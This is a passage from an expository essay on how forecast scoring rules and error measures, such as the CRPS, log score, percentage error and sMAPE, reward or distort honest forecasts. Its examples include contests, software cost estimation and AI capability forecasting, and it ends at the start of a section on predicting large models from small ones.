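The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does give credit for near misses. Let *F*(*x*) be the stated probability that the outcome is at most *x*. For each threshold *x* this is a forecast of a yes/no event, which the grader can score with the Brier score. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds:

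CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*

Here 1{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 if the outcome is at most *x* and 0 otherwise. Suppose the outcome is 8 hours for the forecaster who thinks a time horizon of 2, 8 or 32 hours equally likely. Between 2 and 8 hours, *F* is 1/3 and the indicator is 0. Between 8 and 32 hours, *F* is 2/3 and the indicator is 1. The squared difference is 1/9 in both ranges, so her CRPS is 6 × 1/9 + 24 × 1/9, or 3.3 hours. Her expected CRPS over the three possible outcomes is 6.7 hours. If she puts all her probability on a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so pretending to be certain of 8 hours would raise her expected CRPS to 10 hours.

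Many contests ask for a few percentiles instead of a full curve and grade each one with quantile loss. For a stated quantile *x* at level *α* (0.9 for the 90th percentile), the loss is *α*(*y* − *x*) if the outcome *y* is above *x* and (1 − *α*)(*x* − *y*) if it is below, which is equivalent to the formula in *Point predictions and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2025). Averaging this loss over all levels from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives the CRPS.

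In other contests, forecasters give probabilities for ranges, such as under 10 hours, 10 to 40 hours and over 40 hours. If the outcome is over 40 hours, the Brier and log scores penalize someone who was certain of the middle range as much as someone who was certain of the lowest. The ranked probability score gives the nearer miss a smaller penalty by applying the Brier score to cumulative probabilities ("under 10 hours", "under 40 hours"). Here the penalty is 1 for the forecaster who was certain of the middle range and 2 for the one who was certain of the lowest.

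### Calibration is only part of a good score

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. She can be calibrated without knowing anything about individual questions. Suppose three forecasters predict failures among 100 models before a safety test, and 30 of the models fail.

| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% for every model | Yes | 0.21 |
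| 10% for 50 models (5 fail) and 50% for the other 50 (25 fail) | Yes | 0.17 |
| 0% and 60% for the same two groups | No | 0.18 |

The first forecaster only states the base rate, so she is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which models to examine first. The third exaggerates but still scores better than she does, because he can tell the two groups apart. A grader who looked only at calibration would rank him last. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the aim of forecasting as making distributions as concentrated as possible while keeping them calibrated, and a proper score rewards both concentration and calibration.

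Graders often convert an average score into a "skill score" by comparing it with the average score of a simple reference forecast, such as the base rate. With the Brier score, skill is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's average to the reference's, so the second forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.17/0.21, or 19%. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying rule is proper.

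With one question and a reference forecast of 30%, the reference's Brier penalty is 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Dividing a forecaster's penalty by the reference's therefore makes a non-event count more than five times as much as an event, so a forecaster who believes 30% gets the best expected score by reporting 7%. Percentage error has the same fault, since it also divides by something that depends on the outcome. Over many independent questions, the reference's average penalty hardly depends on any one outcome, and Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible for the Brier skill score. Subtracting the reference's score instead of dividing by it avoids the problem altogether.

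### Grading only the disasters

People often examine forecasts only after a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses these cases to introduce a general problem. If graders look only at the occasions when a disaster occurred, someone who always predicts disaster gets a perfect score.

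The same thing happens with forecasts of quantities. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal and unpredictable noise with twice the signal's variance. One forecaster knows the signal and states the correct distribution. A second knows nothing about individual cases and always states the overall distribution of outcomes. The third, an "extremist", knows the signal but shifts every forecast upward by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes.

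| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Overall distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores by far the worst when all outcomes are counted, but the best when only the highest 5% are. The log score and absolute error show the same reversal.

Grading only the extreme cases is the same as giving each penalty a weight of 1 if the outcome is extreme and 0 otherwise. As with point forecasts, a weight that depends on the outcome changes which forecast scores best on average, and that forecast is now the true distribution multiplied by the weight and rescaled. Forecasters therefore score best by reporting what they would expect if they already knew the outcome would be extreme.

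Selecting cases by outcome also makes good forecasters look biased. In the simulation, when the outcome is 3, the correct forecaster's central forecast was on average only 1, because extreme outcomes are mostly due to noise that nobody could have predicted. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same effect in a shop that checks its demand forecasts only on days when the strawberries sell out by noon. Similarly, an audit of the largest jumps in AI capability would find that even ideal forecasters had underestimated them, so it can't show that forecasters are biased. Lerch and colleagues advise selecting cases by forecast instead. For example, a grader can safely collect every case where someone gave a disaster at least an 80% chance and count how often the disaster happened.

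The dilemma is worst when events are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small enough, the correct forecaster scored best even on the extreme cases.

A grader who cares most about extreme outcomes can put the weight inside the score. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ *w*(*x*) (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*

The weight *w*(*x*) now applies to thresholds, which the grader fixes in advance, and every outcome counts. Each term is still a Brier score with a fixed weight, so the sum is proper. Suppose the grader counts only thresholds above 20 hours, and the forecaster again thinks 2, 8 and 32 hours equally likely. She expects a penalty of 2.7 if she states her beliefs and 8 if she claims to be certain of 32 hours, because that claim is heavily penalized when the outcome is 2 or 8 hours. If the grader had instead used the ordinary CRPS but counted only outcomes above 20 hours,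 her honest forecast would have received a penalty of 11.3 when the outcome was 32 hours, and the false claim of certainty would have received none.

A weighted rule with an on/off weight can't distinguish between forecasts that differ only below the threshold. Lerch and colleagues also tested whether weighted scores make it easier to tell which of two forecasters is worse, and in several of their simulations the ordinary log score did as well or better. They see no obvious similar fix for point forecasts.

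### When every forecast is somewhat wrong

Propriety guarantees that the true distribution has the lowest expected penalty, but it doesn't determine which of two wrong forecasts scores better. Nearly all real forecasts are wrong to some extent, so Buchweitz and colleagues worked out which errors the common proper rules penalize least.

Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Two forecasters get the centre right, but one states a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other states 2.

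| Extra expected penalty compared with the truth | Half the true spread | Twice the true spread |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.046 | 0.092 |
| Log score | 0.81 | 0.32 |

The CRPS favours the overconfident forecaster, and the log score favours the underconfident one.

The CRPS result has a short proof. The extra penalty is the squared gap between the forecast's and the truth's cumulative curves, added up over all thresholds, so swapping the forecast and the truth doesn't change it. Stating a spread of 2 when the truth is 1 therefore gets the same extra penalty as stating 1 when the truth is 2. The latter is the same mistake as stating a half when the truth is 1, on a scale twice as large. Since the CRPS is in the units of the outcome, doubling the scale doubles the penalty. So when the true spread is 1, the extra penalty for stating 2 is exactly twice the extra penalty for stating a half.

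This proof works whenever the forecast is a stretched or shrunken copy of the true distribution, even if that distribution isn't a bell curve. It also covers the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities. Two other proper rules favour the stretched copy: the quadratic score, a version of the Brier score for densities, and the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the forecast's mean and variance. The spherical score penalizes the two errors equally.

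For a quantity that can't be negative, stretching the distribution also raises its level. If the true distribution gives equal chances to 2, 8 and 32 hours, halving every number (1, 4 and 16) adds 2.3 hours to the expected penalty under the CRPS, while doubling every number (4, 16 and 64) adds 4.7. A CRPS computed in hours therefore favours forecasts of capability that are too low over forecasts that are too high by the same factor. This bias is milder than that of percentage error, because the honest forecast still gets the best expected score. If the grader computes the CRPS on the logarithm of the hours, the two errors receive the same penalty.

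The direction of error that the log score favours depends on the kind of distribution. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that it favours too large a spread for normal, Laplace, exponential, gamma and Weibull distributions, and for the log-spread of a lognormal. It favours too small a scale for the inverse gamma distribution. It also favours values that are too low for parameters that control a distribution's shape, such as those of the Pareto and beta distributions, and for the average of a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts of accidents.

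Two of these cases are close to questions people ask about risk. If the true average is 10 incidents a year and the count follows a Poisson distribution, the extra penalty under the log score is 1.9 for a forecast of 5 and 3.1 for a forecast of 20. If an event has the same chance of happening at every moment and the true average wait is 10 years, the extra penalty is 0.19 for a forecast averaging 20 years and 0.31 for one averaging 5. In both cases the log score penalises the more reassuring error less. For the waiting time, the CRPS penalises the more alarming error less, with an extra penalty of 0.8 years for the forecast of 5 and 1.7 years for the forecast of 20.

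The CRPS and the quadratic, spherical, energy and Dawid–Sebastiani scores all penalize shifting a whole distribution up by a fixed amount, such as five hours, as much as shifting it down by the same amount. The log score does too if the distribution is symmetric. The uneven penalties in these rules therefore mostly apply to forecasts that are wrong by a factor, which is the natural kind of error for quantities that grow by multiples.

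Giving each threshold *x* a weight of 1/*x*, which is the same as computing the CRPS on logarithms, makes the penalties for doubling and halving equal, but the penalties for shifts of five hours up and down then differ. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that no weighting makes the penalties equal in both cases. The weight of 1/*x* does leave the rule proper, unlike the weight of 1/*y* in percentage error.

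#### Effects on real rankings

The Covid-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of deaths in each US state. Buchweitz and colleagues ranked ten of its leading forecasters by the log score and by the CRPS, using forecasts from April 2020 to March 2023. The four forecasters with the widest distributions ranked an average of 2 places higher under the log score, while the four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places higher under the CRPS. None of these eight ranked lower under the score that favoured its group. Switching from the log score to the CRPS moved one forecaster from sixth to second and another from fourth to eighth. The Hub's combined forecast came first under both.

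The same pattern appeared among leading teams in the M5 Uncertainty Competition, where nearly 900 teams forecast nine quantiles of retail sales. In both datasets the forecasters had submitted only quantiles, so Buchweitz and colleagues filled in the rest of each distribution before computing the scores. Their method for doing this could have affected the log score in particular.

A third test used 30 climate models and their simulated summer temperature extremes. Wherever a model's distribution was too wide, replacing it with one too narrow by the same factor reduced the extra penalty under the CRPS, and this held for all 30 models. Under the log score, the extra penalty fell for all 30 when distributions that were too narrow were made too wide by the same factor. Neither change made the forecasts more accurate in ratio terms, so the improvement came entirely from the scoring rule.

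In the Covid-19 data, where the distributions of deaths had long upper tails, the log score also penalised forecasts shifted up more than forecasts shifted down by the same amount.

The CRPS gives more weight to questions with large numbers, so forecasters can improve their average score by skipping those questions. Forecasters often skipped questions in the Covid-19 Hub. In one analysis, only 28 of 71 forecasters submitted full forecasts for at least 60% of the weeks.

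#### Hedging against a changed world

Uneven penalties can also give forecasters a reason to depart from their best estimate. Buchweitz and colleagues consider someone who has learned the correct distribution from past data but suspects that its spread will change. Suppose the spread was 1 and is equally likely to become 2 or 0.5. Under the log score, the best single bell curve has a spread of about 1.46. For a waiting time with a past average of 1 year and a future average of either 2 years or half a year, the best single forecast of the same type has an average of 1.25 years under the log score and about 1.14 years under the CRPS. Under the quadratic score, its average is below the past average of 1 year.

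It is debatable whether this counts as dishonesty, because someone who expects the spread to double or halve no longer believes in the original curve. If she can report an equal mixture of the two new curves, a proper rule guarantees that no other forecast has a lower expected penalty. The result matters most for forecasters who suspect a change but can't say how likely it is, and for models that can only produce one type of curve.

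Some scoring rules penalize errors unevenly by design. In *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting*, Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2020) built a strictly proper scoring rule, related to the CRPS, with an adjustable setting that penalizes errors on one side more heavily. They had in mind policymakers who would rather be too pessimistic about employment than too optimistic.

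### Competing for a single prize

Proper rules encourage honest forecasts from people who want to minimize their expected penalty. A contestant who wants to win needs a lower penalty than everyone else, and a dishonest forecast can make that more likely. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters, one who thinks an event is 80% likely and another who thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she reports 95% while the second stays honest, she wins if the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 80% by her own estimate.

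A perfect forecaster may even have no chance of winning a forecasting competition. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, where an event has a true probability of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens, and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice can win only by forecasting above 90% or below 10%. If she says 95%, for example, she wins if the event happens.

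Point forecasts have the same problem. Suppose a benchmark score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and three contestants all enter 50, which is both the mean and the median. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning. A contestant who enters 49 instead is closest, and so wins, whenever the score is below 49.5, which is almost half the time.

Andrew Landgraf did this when he won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the other contestants' likely entries as well as the games, and then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Prizes needn't be money, as in the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament that gave the top 2% the title of superforecaster.

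#### Do more questions restore honesty?

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a contest can reward distorted forecasts even when it has many questions, although many organizers assume that luck then averages out and exaggeration stops helping. For example, every event might have a true probability of either 90% or 10%, with one forecaster who knows which is which and others who always say 50%. She would probably win easily, and her best strategy would be to protect her lead by moving her forecasts towards theirs.

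If a forecaster says 90% and 10%, she falls behind her rivals on the Brier score when fewer than 70% of the events turn out as she expects. If she says 70% and 30%, she falls behind only when fewer than 60% do. Monroe and colleagues compare this to a sports team that slows the game down when it is ahead. They prove that with 32 or more events, the moderated forecasts beat any that are close to her true beliefs, as long as her rivals stay close to 50%.

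The benefit is tiny, though. With 32 events, her chance of losing falls from about 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 180,000. A forecaster who cared even slightly about the accuracy of her published numbers would probably still report honestly. The result is more worrying for anyone who uses the winner's probabilities, because the winner has an incentive to report 70% when the true probability is 90%.

More encouragingly, Monroe and colleagues also prove that two closely matched forecasters who are sufficiently uncertain about each other's entries will report nearly what they believe. The researchers expect this to fail with several strong contestants, because each then has to beat the best of the others and has a reason to exaggerate again. This expectation fits the behaviour of actual winners better than the two-forecaster theorem does.

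#### Prize rules that keep forecasters honest

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a prize rule must use chance to make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy. Under a rule without chance, each possible entry either wins or loses for any given outcomes and rival entries. Contestants can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some different entries must do equally well.

Their alternative is a lottery in which each of *n* contestants starts with a 1/*n* chance of the prize. The organizer compares each contestant's Brier score with the average of the others' scores, then adds 1/*n* times the difference to the contestant's chance if the contestant did better, or subtracts it if the contestant did worse. The chance of winning rises linearly as the contestant's own Brier score falls, so the entry with the lowest expected score has the best chance. In the earlier example, the forecaster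 who believes 80% expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and a 48.5% chance if she reports 100%.

However, the lottery is bad at finding the best forecaster. With 100 contestants, even a perfect forecaster among hopeless rivals has only a 2% chance of winning. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. It finds the best forecaster given enough questions, but Frongillo and colleagues note that the original guarantee required about a million questions for 100 contestants. They prove that the required number of questions grows more slowly than the original analysis suggested, but still faster than the number of contestants. The 2017 Kaggle contest had 442 contestants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes/no questions.

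Frongillo and colleagues propose a compromise in which the chance of winning rises smoothly with the total score, so that a small change in one forecast can't decide the contest. This guarantees only that forecasters report something close to their beliefs, but the number of questions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of contestants. No method can do fundamentally better, even if everyone is honest. Monroe and colleagues suggest the simpler step of revealing less on the leaderboard during the contest, so that contestants don't know whether they are far ahead or behind. An organizer could also pay everyone according to their own score, which restores the original guarantee but loses the publicity of a large prize.

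Honest prize rules have two further limits. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, none of them can favour the forecaster who is more accurate by the log score, because the log score's penalties are unbounded. Also, no prize rule can reliably identify the best forecaster if the questions are copies of one another, since a hundred copies contain no more information than one. AI contests that rely heavily on METR's time horizons may come close to this.

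## Simulations and refitted data: how percentage errors pick low forecasts

In a simulation, the experimenter writes the process that produces the outcomes and so knows which forecaster understands it best. Gneiting ran one with 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. Each day's price is the square of a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's variance is 0.20 times the previous day's price, plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance, plus 0.05, so high prices tend to cluster together. The long-run average price is 1.

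The simulation compares three forecasters. The statistician knows the process and the day's variance, and reports the mean, which equals that variance. The optimist forecasts 5 every day, and the pessimist forecasts 0.05 every day. Gneiting later adds a fourth, "Mr. Bayes", who knows what the statistician knows but gives the best forecast under whichever error measure is used.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Forecast-relative error |
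|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The last two columns are ratios, so 1.00 means an average error of 100%. Of the original three forecasters, the statistician has the lowest squared error, the pessimist has the lowest absolute and percentage errors, and the optimist has the lowest forecast-relative error.

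The statistician has the lowest squared error because she reports the mean, which minimizes expected squared error. But the figures in that column are less reliable than 100,000 forecasts would suggest. The formula for the process implies a long-run average squared error of about 11 for her, more than twice what she got. Much of that average comes from very rare, enormous prices, and this run evidently had fewer of them than expected.

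Under absolute error, she narrowly loses to the pessimist. The best forecast is the median, which is only 0.455 times the variance, so her forecast is more than twice the best one and is too high on 68% of days. The pessimist's forecast is almost zero, so it misses by nearly the whole price, an average of 0.96. Mr. Bayes reports the median and has an average error of 0.86, well below both. Absolute error therefore works well here if the forecaster knows to report the median.

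Percentage error, by contrast, favors low forecasts. On days when the price is close to zero, the error is roughly the forecast divided by a tiny number. Those few days determine the average, so the average error is almost proportional to the forecast. The optimist's forecast is 100 times the pessimist's, and his average percentage error is also 100 times as large. Mr. Bayes, the best-informed forecaster, gets the best score by ignoring what he knows and forecasting 0.0000000001 every day, which gives an error of 100%.

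When a forecaster always gives the same forecast, their average forecast-relative error is their average absolute error divided by that forecast. The optimist's is 4.35 divided by 5, or 0.87, which is lower than the statistician's even though his average absolute error is more than four times hers. The pessimist's average absolute error is similar to the statistician's, but dividing it by a forecast of 0.05 multiplies it by 20.

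This example is extreme, because few quantities fall so close to zero so often, and no real analyst would keep forecasting 0.05. Software projects are a better test, because their costs are uncertain by moderate factors and never come near zero.

### Choosing between models of software cost

Software engineers build models that predict how many hours of work a project will take, usually from some measure of its size. For decades they mostly compared these models by "mean magnitude of relative error" (MMRE), which is the average size of the errors as a percentage of the actual effort.

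In *A simulation study of the model evaluation criterion MMRE*, Foss, Stensrud and colleagues (2003) generated artificial projects from a known model and checked whether MMRE would pick that model over its competitors. It often picked a model that underestimated effort instead. Their 2002 working paper of the same title concluded that 15 to 25 years of results were unreliable and might have misled the whole discipline. The journal version says only that MMRE "does not always select the best model" and that the findings cast some doubt on earlier comparisons. The milder wording seems right, because a simulation can show that a criterion fails under some conditions, but an earlier comparison came out wrong only if its models differed in how much they over- or underestimated.

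Suppose actual effort scatters around the true model's prediction by a factor of 2, following a lognormal distribution, and a rival model predicts 38% less for every project. The rival is useless for budgeting, since about three projects in four will exceed its prediction. But its expected percentage error is 51%, against 65% for the true model. In a comparison on 30 projects, the rival would have the lower percentage error about nine times in ten. With squared log-ratio error, the true model would score better 97% of the time.

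If we select models by percentage error, we choose the wrong one more often as we collect more projects. With 100 projects, we would select the rival almost every time, because it has the lower expected percentage error and a larger sample shows this more reliably.

Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation*, also compared the two measures in simulations and found log-ratio error far superior for choosing between models. He simulated outcomes by multiplying the true prediction by a random factor. This kind of scatter suits log-ratio error best, but it is a reasonable assumption for project costs, since large projects usually miss their estimates by more hours than small ones.

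### Fitting a model by percentage error

Modellers use these measures to fit models as well as to choose between them. Tofallis points out that a model fitted by percentage error does not predict a simple statistic such as the mean or the median, and he proves that least squares on the log-ratio predicts the geometric mean. If effort varies as in the calculation above, about three in four projects would take more effort than the percentage-error model predicts, and half would take more than the log-ratio model predicts.

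The weighting that lowers a single forecast also lowers a fitted model's predictions. *Using the Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (2015) shows that minimizing average percentage error is equivalent to minimizing absolute error with each case weighted by one over its outcome. Low outcomes therefore get more weight and pull the predictions toward them.

The same paper proves that, under suitable conditions, a model fitted this way approaches the lowest possible expected percentage error as the data grow. Because low forecasts minimize that error, the model's forecasts would still be too low even with unlimited data.

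Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl (2022), in *When should we (not) use the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE)*, argue that software effort is approximately lognormal, in which case the most likely value minimizes expected percentage error. They conclude that MMRE suits estimates of the most likely effort but not of the median or mean. Their conclusion is correct for that purpose, and some estimators do understand their task that way. But a client who hears "most likely 620 hours" would probably not guess that, if the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 2, the job has a 76% chance of taking longer.

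### Combining real forecasts

The same bias appears when an analyst chooses how to combine other people's forecasts. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* (2016) tested several ways of combining stock-price forecasts from a commercial database of analysts' estimates. Methods that always give a lower result than the mean or median generally scored better on measures based on percentage error, while methods that always give a higher result did better on measures based on forecast-relative error.

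This evidence is valuable because the forecasts and outcomes were real and no one had deliberately added a pessimistic forecaster to the group. It also shows how a group forecast could become biased even when none of its members is. Suppose three people forecast time horizons of 10, 20 and 40 hours. Their ordinary mean is 23.3 hours, their geometric mean is 20 and their harmonic mean (one over the average of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/40) is 17.1. An organizer who tests all three methods on past questions and keeps the one with the lowest percentage error will tend to pick the harmonic mean, and may take the result as proof that it is more accurate.

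### How well the alternatives work

Returning to squared error would bring back the problem that made percentages popular. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, describe Chatfield's re-examination of the M-Competition, an early contest between forecasting methods on 1,001 data series. Just five of the series largely determined the rankings by root mean squared error. Scoring forecasts of different quantities together requires some way of removing the units, and statisticians have proposed several that are meant to avoid the faults of percentage error.

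The table compares the best forecasts under some of these error measures for a lognormal quantity that is uncertain by a factor of 2. The last column shows how far the total would fall short if someone added up such forecasts for many independent projects.

| Error measure | Best answer | Shortfall in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage error | 0.62 × median | 51% |
| Squared error divided by the outcome | 0.79 × median | 38% |
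| Squared log-ratio error | median | 21% |
| Symmetric percentage error (sMAPE) | median | 21% |
| Scaled error (MASE) | median | 21% |
| Squared error | 1.27 × median | none |

#### Log-ratio error

Log-ratio error removes the preference for low forecasts if the reader wants a typical value, but not if the reader wants a total or an expected cost. Those depend on the arithmetic mean, which is higher than the geometric mean that forecasts fitted this way estimate. If its costs are uncertain by a factor of 2, a firm that fits its cost model this way and adds up the predictions would budget about a fifth too little. When the scatter is lognormal, multiplying each prediction by exp(*s*²/2) corrects this, where *s* is the standard deviation of the log errors. For uncertainty by a factor of 2, the correction raises every prediction by 27%.

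*Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio*, written for space scientists who model electrons in the radiation belts, proposes two ways to summarize log-ratios as percentages, which are easier to read. "Median symmetric accuracy" takes the median size of the log-ratios and converts it into a percentage, so forecasts of half and double the outcome both count as 100% off. "Symmetric signed percentage bias" keeps the sign, so it indicates whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. The second measure would be a useful addition to any published track record, because an average of unsigned errors can't show direction.

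Taking the median of the errors instead of their mean stops a few very large errors from dominating, but it gives up consistency. Suppose a forecaster thinks 2, 8 and 32 hours are equally likely. A forecast of 8 hours would be off by two, zero or two doublings, so its median error is two. A forecast of 4 hours would be off by one, one or three, so its median error is one. The forecast of 4 hours therefore scores better than 8, even though she considers 4 hours impossible.

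#### Symmetric percentage error

Symmetric percentage error, or sMAPE, divides the miss by the average of the forecast and the outcome, so it cannot exceed 200% for positive quantities. If the outcome is 40 hours, forecasts of 20 and 80 hours both have an error of 67% because each is off by a factor of two. The measure is symmetric only for equal ratios like these. When two forecasts miss by the same number of hours, the low one has the larger error, so a forecast of 20 hours has an error of 67% and a forecast of 60 hours has an error of 40%.

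R-bloggers calls it "a complete mystery" which forecast minimizes expected sMAPE, but the answer is known in some cases. sMAPE depends only on the ratio of forecast to outcome and treats a ratio and its inverse alike, so the median is the best forecast if the predictive distribution is a single symmetric hump on a logarithmic scale. With other distributions, an extreme forecast can score better than the median, because sMAPE is capped at 200% and a huge miss is hardly worse than a large one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI progress stalls at a time horizon of 10 hours, a 20% chance that it reaches 100 hours and a 40% chance that it takes off to 1,000 hours. The expected sMAPE is 131% for the median forecast of 100 hours, but only 111% for a forecast of either 10 or 1,000 hours.

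#### Scaled error

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, because other measures often failed on ordinary data. They tried to score four simple methods on three real series: a series from a forecasting competition, Disney's monthly stock returns and monthly lubricant sales. Some of these contain zeros, negative values or runs of identical values, which make percentage errors and several other measures infinite or undefined. Even sMAPE, which is meant to be an absolute error, can be negative. MASE was the only measure they tabulated that worked on every series.

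MASE divides each miss by the average miss, on past data, of a naive method that forecasts no change from one period to the next. A value of 2 means the forecasts missed by twice as much as the naive method did on the past data. Since the divisor comes from the past, it can't depend on the outcome, so the best forecast is still the median, as *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* also notes.

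Scaled error suits growing quantities less well. If successive time horizons were 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, the naive method missed by 3.75 hours on average. A forecast of 24 hours for an outcome of 32 is only 25% too low, but its scaled error is 2.1, and the same 25% miss will produce a larger scaled error with every further doubling. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* makes a similar point about dividing a series by its mean, which doesn't solve the problem of scale when there is a strong trend. Taking logarithms first does solve it, because past changes are then one doubling each and the miss is 0.4 of a doubling.

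Another way to express error as a percentage is to add up all the misses and divide by the sum of all the outcomes. In the two questions from the beginning, the outcomes were 10 and 40 hours, so someone who answered 10 both times and someone who answered 40 both times would each score 60%. Everyone has the same divisor, so the ranking is the same as under absolute error. The drawback is that the largest quantities again have the most influence on the scores.

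#### A loss function built from the user's preferences

Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, takes a different approach, based on research he began at the US Census Bureau. He considers predictions for many places at one date, such as county populations. An error of 500 people is serious for a county of 1,000 and negligible for one of a million, but he thinks a given percentage error should still count for more in the larger place.

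Coleman's formula is *m*^*p* × *y*^*q*, where *m* is the size of the miss and *y* is the outcome. The exponent *p* is positive, *q* is negative and their sum is positive. Percentage error has *p* = 1 and *q* = −1, which add up to zero, so it treats a 10% error in a village and a 10% error in a city as equally bad. To set the exponents, Coleman would show a decision-maker combinations of miss and outcome, ask how acceptable each is on a scale from 0% to 100%, and fit the formula to the answers. When predictions are used to divide a fixed resource, he recommends a special case borrowed from rules for allocating seats in parliaments, which is squared error divided by the outcome.

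This is a sensible way to decide how much large and small places should matter, but it doesn't remove the bias, because the formula still gives more weight to penalties when outcomes are low. In the special case, the forecast with the best expected score is the harmonic mean of the predictive distribution, which is 4.6 hours if 2, 8 and 32 hours are equally likely. The bias would hardly show in forecasts of county populations, which are fairly predictable, but it would show in forecasts of AI capabilities a year or two ahead.

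### When the choice hardly matters

The best evidence against these concerns comes from *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, the large empirical comparison that found only small discrepancies between measures. It judged forecasting methods by their average rank, and the measures agreed most closely within each family (percentage, relative or scaled). This suggests that the measure will seldom make much difference to someone choosing between standard statistical methods.

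The lognormal case helps explain how both that and the software results can be true. A forecaster who honestly reports her median has an expected percentage error exp(*s*²/2) times the lowest she could have obtained by forecasting below it.

| Uncertainty | Error when reporting the median | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.1 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 34% | 31% |
| Factor of 2 | 65% | 51% |
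| Factor of 4 | 218% | 83% |

When people can predict a quantity within about 10%, aiming low gains almost nothing, and any real difference in skill will outweigh it. When they are uncertain by a factor of 2, the gain is large enough to hide a difference in skill. An honest forecaster with that uncertainty has an average error of 65%, and a less informed rival, uncertain by a factor of 2.5, could roughly match that by entering about 0.4 times his own median. When uncertainty exceeds a factor of 2.5, even a forecast of zero, which always has an error of 100%, beats an honest median.

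When uncertainty is symmetric, squared and absolute error also favor the same forecast, because the mean and the median are equal. The choice of error measure barely changes the rankings if the competing methods all estimate roughly the same summary of the data. The stock-price study was different because some of its methods always gave lower answers than others.

Quantities that are often zero are another exception. In *Mean-based error measures for intermittent demand forecasting*, Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2014) argue that almost all known measures rank forecasters wrongly for products that sell only occasionally. They propose grading forecasts against the average of the underlying process instead of each day's sales, which requires the grader to know or estimate that average. Covid-19 outcomes had long upper tails, and the rankings of Covid-19 forecasters also changed when the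 scoring rule did.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the time horizon at the end of the year was uncertain by a factor of about 1.8. If Cotra's beliefs were lognormal and correct, reporting the median of 24 hours would give an expected percentage error of 53%, and reporting 17 hours would give 44%. A forecast 30% too low would therefore reduce the expected error by about a sixth, even on a question only a year ahead. For a forecast several years ahead, uncertain by a factor of 4, a low enough forecast would reduce it by more than half.

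## Predicting large models from small ones: the error measures in use

Training a large language model is expensive, so developers first train small ones and use them to predict how the large one will perform. Researchers backtest these prediction methods by setting aside the results of a large or recent model, predicting them from smaller or earlier models, and comparing the predictions with the actual results.

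The usual method is to fit a curve to the small models and extend it. For a model's loss, which is its average log score for predicting the next piece of text, *Ambiguous Fits* describes the most popular curve:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is a floor that no amount of training can get below. The developer finds the values of *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β that best fit the small models, then enters the large model's *N* and *D* to get the prediction.

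Researchers predict benchmark accuracy with a different curve, often S-shaped, because scores level off near 100%. Some predict accuracy directly from compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Others predict loss first, then accuracy from loss.

### Percentage error on loss

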